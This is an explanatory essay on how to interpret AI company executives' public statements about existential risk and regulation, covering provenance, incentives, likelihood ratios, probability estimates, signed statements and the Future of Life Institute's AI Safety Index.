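# How to read AI company executives' statements on existential risk and regulation

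## What an executive's statement can and cannot show

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies have said publicly, some of them for more than a decade, that the technology could destroy human civilisation, and they have kept building it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said on a podcast in 2023 that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe was about 10–25%. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on regulating high-risk AI, cites the original source of both remarks. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, calls AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he is in the race because he thinks it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial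 Superintelligence* (2025). When Anthropic registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it told prospective buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of that, though writers differ on how large the harm must be.

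Warning about AI while building it is less contradictory than it looks. Amodei (2026), who does both, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so a careful company can reduce it. He says Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But an executive with no fear of AI would build it too, so readers need other evidence to tell which executives are worried. People whose worry outweighed their reasons to build have often left, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and so are no longer among the executives.

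### Stated view, belief, position and conduct

The speakers who matter are chief executives, founders, chief scientists and heads of policy, but they don't all have the same authority. A chief executive can commit the company. A chief scientist may know the technology better without being able to commit the company. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Fortune, 2023). That was a scientist's opinion, though it also suited his employer. A head of policy usually presents what the company has decided to ask for.

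Readers of these statements can easily confuse four things. The stated view is what the executive has said or signed. The private belief is what he or she thinks. The company position is what the company formally asks of governments, and company conduct is what it does with its money, staff and models.

Two Microsoft executives publicly expressed different views in 2023. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, signed a statement on extinction risk, while Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told an interviewer that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human-level ability. The newsletter Obsolete reports both in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, its survey of what technology leaders had said on the subject by late 2024. Neither Scott's signature nor Nadella's remark shows what Microsoft asked of any government.

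Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a harder case because the categories overlap in its documents. Amodei publishes essays on his personal website under his own name, but in them he also commits the company to admitting embedded evaluators, meaning outside inspectors with access like an employee's, so the same text contains both a stated view and a corporate promise. The S-1, the form a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells stock to the public, is the company's own text. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the filing presents slowing down as something Anthropic would do only together with the rest of the industry, and the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. That is a critic's paraphrase, and the filing's own wording should take precedence. If the paraphrase is fair, the plan is in tension with Amodei's proposal in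 November that legislation should set speed limits on that process. That tension would be between his stated view and the company's plans. It would not settle what he believes, since someone can fear AI and still run a company that competes hard.

### Risk, competition and regulation

Executives' statements also differ in whether they address how large the risk is, what competition forces the company to do, or which rules the speaker wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) covers all three in a few pages. He lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as risks, says that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, and asks for evaluators and coordination between companies and then between governments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted in Time's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, expressed unease about the responsibility, "probably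 too much", that falls on the people leading the technology. He gave no probability, made no claim about rivals and asked for no rule.

An executive's view on one subject is a poor guide to their view on another. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked on television in 2023 about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, speaks of existential risk but also urges the United States to race China to the most capable systems. Both examples come from Obsolete.

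An executive's knowledge also varies by subject. Executives know their own company's plans better than any outsider does. They have a partial advantage in judging the size of the risk, because they see models that the public has not seen. For that reason, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* calls it reckless to dismiss insiders' warnings, although it concedes that the warnings are impossible to validate. Executives are mostly guessing about what rivals would do if the company slowed down, and it is convenient for them to guess that rivals would go ahead anyway, because that excuses the company for going ahead.

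A probability is of little use without the event, the period and any conditions that the speaker attached to it. Nolan describes Amodei's 10–25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's 2023 wording as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which includes disasters that most people survive. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is even vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats that figure beside an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. The two figures are not comparable, because only Hubinger's is specifically for extinction and covers a set period. Schmidt also defined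 existential risk more broadly than extinction, as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed".

An executive's estimate of risk can be sincere without being a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton, who has himself offered 10–20%, telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess." Proof that an executive honestly believes in a 20% chance of catastrophe would establish what the executive believes but leave the chance itself as uncertain as before.

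### Audiences

What an executive gains or loses by a warning depends on who is listening.

Statements to investors are subject to the most formal rules. A company that sells shares in the United States must disclose the risks to its business and invites lawsuits if it leaves out a known danger, so lawyers for an entirely unworried company might still insist on a paragraph about catastrophe. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the law firms working on the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings would handle this. Anthropic's filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Most of those 93 pages concern ordinary business hazards as well as AI, so their number doesn't show how worried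 the company is. Investors also want reassurance, and thezvi finds the existential passages brief and thinks the company tried to sound as normal as it could.

Sources disagree on whether warnings help or hurt AI companies financially. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an extinction warning also advertises the technology's power. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reported that the September 2026 calls for a slowdown alarmed investors, some of whom sold shares and drove prices down. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares at the time, so the immediate losses fell on shareholders of other companies. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the warning cost the people who gave it money.

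A reputation for worrying about AI can help a company recruit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice; he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. If he is right, an executive who doesn't fear AI would still have a reason to sound concerned in front of engineers who do. *Obsolete* doubts that this motive still mattered much by late 2024, when the companies no longer needed talk of doomsday to attract staff or capital.

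Executives have incentives both to warn lawmakers about AI and to reassure them. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to work together on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that frightening policymakers would be a risky corporate strategy, because it would probably bring more regulation. Critics reply that some regulation suits the largest firms. The motive for reassurance is clearer. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete cites, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping Musk would tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

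The possibility of a lawsuit changes executives' incentives even if they never go to court. A witness under oath faces a penalty for lying, and opposing lawyers can produce old emails. A public warning made outside court may be used years later as evidence that the company knew of a danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic tells investors people could sue it over harm its models cause. A cautious lawyer would advise the chief executive against discussing such dangers on podcasts.

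Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to most people it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of a crash. An executive who knows this may soften the message. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, complains that Amodei did so in an earlier essay. In thezvi's reading, Amodei told newcomers to take the danger seriously, but not so seriously that they would speak plainly about it or demand any sacrifice.

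### Provenance

Provenance is the chain by which words reached the reader. The table gives the main types.

| Provenance | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The words, the date, usually the question | Sincerity, and whatever an editor cut |
| Signed text | Wording that the signer accepted | Who drafted it, and how strongly the signer agrees |
| Sworn testimony | An answer given under penalty for lying | Anything that nobody asked |
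| Leaked document | Words written for insiders | Authenticity, and what the leaker held back |
| Named witness | An account that somebody answers for | Memory, motive and exact wording |
| Anonymous source | That a reporter found the account credible | Who spoke, and with what interest |

The best type of source depends on the question. Few sources are better than a complete recording for showing whether an executive said something. In a 2023 broadcast of *60 Minutes*, for example, Sundar Pichai of Google said the downside of AI is that humanity at some point "loses control of the technology it's developing". The interviewer's voice-over then said that he meant control over disinformation and fake images. As Obsolete notes, a viewer cannot tell whether Pichai went on to say that or the programme supplied it.

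A signature on a joint statement doesn't show how likely the signer thinks the risk is. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The Center for AI Safety, which published the sentence in its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, explains there that it kept the text short because people found it hard to voice such concerns. The short text was easy to sign, and a person who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as one who put it at 50%.

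Private remarks ought to be better evidence than public ones of whether a speaker is sincere, since there are fewer listeners to impress, but they are much harder to check. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were in general more concerned. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives more of Coxon's post, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but was "locked in a race to get there first".

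This is valuable testimony from people who put their names to it, but they are three colleagues whose information overlaps, and none of them quotes a particular executive on a particular day in the passages that circulated. The anonymous testimony is weaker still. An employee of one leading company told Obsolete, after talks "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings", that the founders' concern was usually genuine. The employee was well placed to know but also had an employer to protect, and readers can't weigh one against the other. A founder may also want to sound worried when talking privately with worried staff.

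### The likelihood ratio

A simple piece of probability theory helps with all of these cases. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the executive would make the statement if he held the belief, divided by the probability that he would make it if he did not. It tells a reader how far to move:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement, if a believer) ÷ P(statement, if not)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive is a "believer", someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%. A believer would issue a public warning with probability 0.8, and a non-believer, who likes the attention, would issue one with probability 0.4. A warning is therefore twice as likely from a believer, so hearing one moves the reader's odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and raises their confidence that the executive is a believer to 67%.

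Now suppose the warning would harm the executive's interests, so that a believer would issue it with probability 0.5 and a non-believer with probability only 0.05. The ratio is 10, and confidence that the executive is a believer rises to 91%. Believers give this warning less often than one that does them no harm, but it is far better evidence because non-believers would so rarely give it.

An executive's silence is also evidence. In the first case, a believer stays silent with probability 0.2 and a non-believer with probability 0.6, so silence lowers the reader's confidence that the executive is a believer to 25%. In the costly case, silence lowers that confidence only to about 34%, because half of believers would also stay silent.

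By this arithmetic, a critic who dismisses a warning as hype, and so as a sign that the executive is unworried, cannot also treat silence as a sign that the executive is unworried. If one lowers the estimate, the other has to raise it. Repetition also adds less evidence than it seems to. Multiplying five interviews with the same warning as if they were independent would give odds of 32:1, or 97%, but someone who used the line once for publicity will use it again, so the reader learns almost nothing from the last four. Two readers can also hear the same sentence and reasonably reach different estimates. A sceptic who starts at 20%, for example, reaches only 33% after one such warning.

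Nobody has measured these probabilities for real executives, so we need to find evidence about the non-believers. One approach is to look at executives with money at stake in AI and no reputation for fearing it. Obsolete did this in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and found that Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger, and others said nothing about it. If warnings were simply good for business, we would expect more of these executives to have given them. The comparison is only suggestive, because a company that sells chips or phones may not profit from fear of AI the way a company selling the most capable model might.

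Another approach is to look at what the speaker said when they had less to sell. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" ten months before he started OpenAI. A non-believer had less reason to say such things then, so these statements are stronger evidence of belief, but only of what the two men believed at the time. By November 2023 Altman was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and an essay he wrote in September 2024 doesn't mention extinction. He may have changed his mind, but by then he also had investors, lawyers and regulators to consider, and a believer under that pressure might well have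 written the same essay.

The replies to Amodei's September essay can be read this way too. Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to slow down and added that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* is right that neither reply endorses the whole plan. Someone who didn't believe Musk's three words could have posted them with almost no consequences, but outsiders can later check whether OpenAI keeps Altman's promise.

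## Interviews, essays and signed statements

Most of what outsiders know about executives' views comes from interviews, essays, testimony and joint letters. Most readers see only a sentence quoted in an article that took it from another article, and by then the sentence may have lost its date, the question that prompted it or some of its words. Someone has to check the original to establish what the executive said before anyone can weigh the remark as evidence.

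### Building a record

A usable record has one entry per statement, with the exact words copied from the recording or original text, the question, the date, the occasion and the speaker's job at the time. The compiler also needs to save a copy of the source, because texts disappear. In May 2023 Humanloop, a software company, published a summary of a conversation with Altman, who wanted regulation of future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate or ban existing ones. A notice later replaced the post, saying that OpenAI had requested its removal. Web archives kept the original, according to Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete.

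Leaving out the question can change what an answer means. In June 2023 WIRED asked Nadella whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would arrive. He said he was "not at all worried" and would welcome it, since the industrial revolution had come so late to the parts of the world where he grew up. The question didn't mention extinction. A CBS interviewer had raised it that February, asking about AI going wrong in a way that is "lights out for humanity". As Lovely records, Nadella answered that runaway AI, "if it happens, it's a real problem", and that people should start with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge. A compiler who had only the June remark would count him among those who deny the risk. Across the two interviews, he grants that the danger is possible but doesn't estimate its size.

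It also matters what job the speaker held at the time. Bill Gates signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but, as Obsolete points out, he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020, so he shouldn't be counted among the Microsoft executives who signed. Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, co-wrote a 2025 paper warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons, but he wrote it before he joined the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 index gets the timing of Wang's paper right but is less useful on Yann LeCun. The institute had quoted him in its 2025 evidence as calling worries about existential risk "complete B.S.", and it dropped the quotation in 2026 because he had left Meta. That makes sense when grading a company's present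 leaders, but a historical record should keep the quotation and say when he left.

Denials belong in the record too, since a list of warnings alone would make the industry look unanimous. Silences also belong there, along with their circumstances. Tim Cook heard a question about extinction and didn't answer it. Obsolete found no public statement from C.C. Wei, who runs the chipmaker TSMC, but perhaps nobody had asked him. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Liang would probably stay silent whatever he believed, so his silence is almost no evidence of his views.

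Lovely compiled technology executives' statements on existential risk because he thought the press had neglected the views of Big Tech's leaders. He covers Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, quotes at length and often includes the question the executive was answering. Much of the compilation consists of executives dismissing the risk. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

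The compilation's newest entries date from December 2024, and it has no section on Apple, xAI or any Chinese company, and nothing from Hassabis. Readers supplied some of the most useful entries, including Nadella's CBS interview, so the compilation is probably missing other interviews of that kind. Lovely also lists hearsay about the private opinions of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, alongside public remarks, and the hearsay needs its own label. He gathered the quotations alongside an essay arguing that most Big Tech leaders play the danger down. Someone arguing the opposite might have searched elsewhere and found more warnings.

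### Quotations that went wrong

In June 2015, as he was helping to found OpenAI, Altman made a remark about AI that still circulates in at least two wordings. Lovely quotes him as saying that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". The version that the Future of Life Institute prints begins with "I think that", uses the wording "sort of lead to the end of the world", and does not include the line about companies.

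The small differences in wording affect the reading. Taken literally, "most likely" puts the chance of doom above 50%, which would be among the highest figures any AI executive has given. With "sort of" in the middle and a quip at the end, the remark sounds more like Altman being droll on stage. Lovely himself calls Altman sometimes glib on the subject. The institute credits its wording to a Stanford web page from 2024, nine years after the event. Only the 2015 recording can settle the wording, and it would also give the tone and the question. Until a researcher traces the page back to that recording, the safe course is to paraphrase the remark and not treat it as an estimate.

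A second error is to use an old statement as evidence of a current view. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, quotes this line without a date to support the claim that an understanding of catastrophic risk now "extends to AI company leaders themselves". But Altman wrote the post before OpenAI existed, so it can't show what he thought in late 2025.

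The paper could have cited a post OpenAI published the same month, which said that the company treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". That post states a company position and makes a weaker claim, but it was better evidence because it was current. The 2015 post also makes a narrower point than the short quotation suggests. In the next sentence, Altman said that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human. He was ranking threats by how much they could destroy, and did not say how probable the worst case was.

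The third case is the *60 Minutes* voice-over that narrowed Sundar Pichai's 2023 remark about losing control of the technology to a point about disinformation and fake images. *Obsolete* doubts this narrow reading because Pichai said earlier in the same interview that AI will one day be "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before". The doubt is fair but doesn't show what Pichai meant, which the unedited footage would resolve. A careful record quotes both the remark and the voice-over, attributing the first to Pichai and the second to the interviewer, because the remark alone would make Pichai sound more alarmed than he may have been.

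Even careful collections of quotations get dates wrong. The Future of Life Institute gives 2024 as the date of Hassabis's remark that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, but the Guardian article it links to appeared in October 2023. A year's error is harmless in a list of quotations, but it could mislead someone trying to work out whether Hassabis spoke before or after a particular model, law or funding round.

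### Reading change over time: Sam Altman

Altman has talked about the danger for longer than almost any other chief executive, and his statements seem to vary widely, with much of the variation falling within 2023. In January he made his "lights out" remark about the worst case. OpenAI also published an essay of his that year promising to proceed as if the risks were "existential". Testifying under oath in May, he did not mention extinction when senators asked about his worst fears, according to Lovely. Later that month he signed the statement on extinction risk. By November he expected humanity to survive and thought that "we're heading towards the best world ever".

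These remarks needn't conflict, because they address different questions. Suppose Altman put the chance of extinction at 5% throughout 2023. He could then honestly name extinction as the worst case in January, sign a statement in May saying that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and predict in November that humanity would survive. The testimony is harder to reconcile with that belief, since a question about the worst outcome gave him an obvious chance to mention extinction.

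His tone was calmer over the next two years. In December 2024 he told a New York Times conference that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches the human mind, would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and that many of the safety worries belonged to a later stage. In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". At a summit in India in 2026 he said that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do, and that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms". The Future of Life Institute concludes that his communications have become "slightly more optimistic".

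The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Later that month Altman signed a letter warning about AI-derived bioweapons, and in September he agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* adds that he suggested OpenAI might delay its long-expected share offering to focus on safety. So the drift towards optimism had at least paused.

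New evidence might explain Altman's calmer period. By 2025 he had seen several generations of models reach the public, and he may have concluded that the danger was smaller or further off. If so, others with similar evidence should have relaxed too, and the record is mixed. Amodei told an interviewer in November 2024 that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". But the Future of Life Institute judged that by early 2026 his warnings had become sharper, while Altman still sounded sanguine.

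A difference in audience can explain why a founder speaks one way to engineers and another to senators, but not why he changes his message to the same listeners. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to license AI companies, and in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Something besides the audience had changed, but it may not have been his fear of the technology, since both statements were opinions about rules.

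The remaining explanation is incentives. Lovely argues that investors, lawyers and regulators made the founders more optimistic as their companies grew. He also points to a specific motive for playing down AGI. Under OpenAI's contract at the time, Microsoft would lose access to the technology once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives saw the clause as a way to get better terms. An executive who may want to declare AGI early has a reason to play down its significance. The general argument fits the years to 2025 better than it fits 2026, when Altman became more cautious again with a share offering in prospect. A different incentive, such as fear of regulators, may have taken over by then, but if incentives can explain both more warnings and fewer, neither outcome tests the theory. A fairer test would be to identify the incentive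 first and use it to predict whether the next statement will be more or less cautious.

### Probability figures

Executives' percentages attract more attention than anything else they say about risk, and people like to compare them. The table lists what Amodei, Musk and Hassabis have said, with the event, time horizon and condition attached to each figure. For contrast, the last row gives the result of a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

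| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | None given | None given |
| Amodei, 2026 | Roughly 25% | "Catastrophic outcomes" | None reported | None reported |
| Musk, 2023 | "Above zero" | AI kills everyone | None given | None given |
| Musk, 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given | None given |
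| Hassabis, 2025 | No figure | Unclear "how controllable" superintelligence will be | None given | None given |
| Surveyed researchers, 2026 | 12% | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2030 | With efforts to reduce the risk |

The Future of Life Institute attributes the 2026 figure to Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and the wording "catastrophic outcomes" is the institute's. Amodei had already used the same number in 2025, so it's worth checking that the figure appears in the essay before citing the essay for it.

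Amodei's 10–25% and Musk's 10–20% look almost the same, but they may describe quite different fears. In the 2023 podcast, Lovely's transcript shows, Amodei was adding together several dangers: a fault in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI provokes, and a society that simply can't cope. Since every extinction is also a civilisation-scale catastrophe,

P(extinction) ≤ P(civilisation-scale catastrophe)

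so a speaker's figure for catastrophe sets a ceiling on that speaker's figure for extinction. It sets no floor. Someone who puts catastrophe at 25% could put extinction at 20% or at 1%. The same applies to Musk's 10–20%, assuming that extinction is one way for AI to go bad. Nobody can tell from these numbers which of the two men thinks extinction more likely.

A risk estimate without a time horizon is just as hard to interpret. If the chance of disaster were a steady 1% a year, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, over a decade and about 40% over fifty years, so someone with that belief could give either number. The Future of Life Institute reports that Amodei gave 90–95% odds of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, but his 2023 risk figure has no time horizon.

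Conditions matter because many estimates assume that very capable AI gets built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone develops AI that beats humans at every task. Someone who puts that conditional risk at 20% and the chance of such AI at 50% has an overall estimate of 10%, leaving aside disasters from weaker systems. Respondents to the Queensland and MIT survey were given a different condition, and put the risk at 12% if people try to reduce the danger and more than 20% if they don't. An executive who says 20% might be making either assumption.

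The survey's figure is the best specified in the table, but it isn't directly comparable with the others. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so the researchers' "catastrophe" includes events far smaller than anything Amodei described.

Refusals to give a figure also need an entry. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his probability of doom in November 2024, he said he had never liked the phrase and that people should measure risks as they come up. His answer doesn't mean his estimate had fallen. The institute's evidence has no figure from Hassabis, but he has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous", so the missing figure doesn't indicate low concern.

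### Signed statements

How much you can learn from a signature depends on what the signer agreed to. Signers of the 2023 statement agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability or date, and it doesn't require anyone to do anything. It also doesn't distinguish between AI that escapes control and people who misuse AI, though those who fear the first often want very different policies from those who fear the second.

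Readers tend to fill such gaps themselves. Gendron (2023), *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war*, covered the statement for Business Insider on 30 May, under a headline in which three chief executives compare the risk with nuclear war. The sentence they signed calls both priorities, without claiming that they are equally likely or equally bad.

A missing signature is weak evidence as well. The Future of Life Institute lists signers by company: four from Anthropic, including its president Daniela Amodei; three each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind; and xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Musk isn't on the list, although he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" as early as 2014, while some people who did sign have hardly spoken on the subject.

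The more a statement demands, the more we should be able to learn about the people who sign it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute circulated a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's notes on leaders' communication list only one chief executive as a signatory, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai. A leader who signs the statement endorses a ban on work his own company might want to do. A refusal to sign is harder to interpret, because someone could fear superintelligence and still think a ban unworkable.

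A broader group of company leaders signed the bioweapons letter of June 2026. Axios lists Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Wang of Meta among the signatories, and summarises the letter as a warning about AI-derived bioweapons and a call for more safeguards. Meta's inclusion is the most informative because Mark Zuckerberg once called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and the company's public statements on extreme risk had been muted until Wang and others took over its AI work in 2025.

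However, the letter concerns people who use AI to make a pathogen, which is a catastrophic risk but not necessarily an existential one, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second extinction statement. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that worrying about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense", while describing deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical concern. An executive can therefore sign without conceding anything about loss of control. It is also unclear from the summary who would have to adopt the safeguards, though the letter's own wording would show this. A signature is much stronger evidence if the letter asks the signers' own companies to accept limits than if it asks this of laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, or of rivals that release their models openly.

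### The AI Safety Index

Readers can use the Future of Life Institute's index, which already grades executives' public statements, instead of collecting quotations one at a time. The institute publishes it twice a year, and the latest edition as of early December was Summer 2026, released in July. That edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", measures whether leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and whether they raise the matter unprompted and with evidence. Frequency, specificity and prominence all count. The indicator draws on blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not on technical papers or formal safety frameworks, because other indicators cover those.

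The institute's staff gathered public documents, press reports and recordings up to 3 June 2026, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. They gave evidence sheets on each company to a panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance scholar Robert Trager. The panellists gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise and could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute then converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

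The panel didn't grade the indicators separately. Leaders' speech is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing and Public Messaging domain, which also covers whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and what it says about proposed laws, among other things. The table shows the institute's notes on leaders' speech in 2026, the grade for the whole domain, and the earlier grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

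| Company | Note on leaders' public speech, 2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent in warning | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | Sometimes discuss extreme risks | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders often do, Google's do not | C | B− |
| Meta | Muted in the past, more emphasis since 2025 | D− | D+ |
| xAI | Musk warns, the company does not | C | D |
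| Z.ai | Leaders increasingly engage | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely engage | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff engage a little more | C− | D− |
| Mistral | Leaders dismiss the danger | Not graded | D− |

The grades don't measure how openly executives talk about extinction. DeepSeek fell by a full grade point although the institute noted slightly more engagement. Z.ai got a D although its chief executive had signed the call for a ban. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and answering it is one of the ten indicators.

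The domain grade also partly reflects how closely a company's message matches the institute's own view of the danger, so it can't show whether a leader is sincere. A company whose "messaging downplays risks" belongs at D, and an A requires it to advocate stronger standards in public and in legislatures. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and says the evidence for them is thin. He may well believe this, in which case he is telling the public what he thinks, but his company still loses marks for it. A company whose executive privately thought the danger trivial but often warned about it would score higher.

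The institute also campaigns on the issue it grades. Another of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence, so companies get credit on two of the ten, including the survey, for cooperating with the institute. Krueger, one of the seven panellists, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. None of this makes the grades wrong, and people who study extreme risk are bound to be overrepresented among those qualified to judge. But a reader who doubts that the risk is large has reason to expect that a panel chosen by somebody else would have given Mistral a higher grade.

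In the index's favour, the institute publishes the evidence sheets in full, with links, so sceptics can read what each leader said and assign their own grades. The misdated Hassabis quotation was found that way. The institute also admits that it can't verify companies' claims and that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgments.

Small changes in letter grades deserve little attention. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, which fits how the institute appears to assign grades, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3. The institute lists OpenAI's score in the previous edition as 2.31, so the apparent demotion reflects a drop of 0.03.

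### Agreement between coders

The index's most serious weakness as a measurement is that the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether seven experts reading the same sheets came to similar conclusions. Three panellists who all give a C produce an average of 2.0, and so do three who give an A, a C and an F. If the experts disagreed wildly, the average mostly reflects who was on the panel.

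Anyone who sorts statements into categories faces the same difficulty, and social scientists have a standard check for it. Two people, called coders, classify the same statements separately, and the researcher then measures how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

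Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

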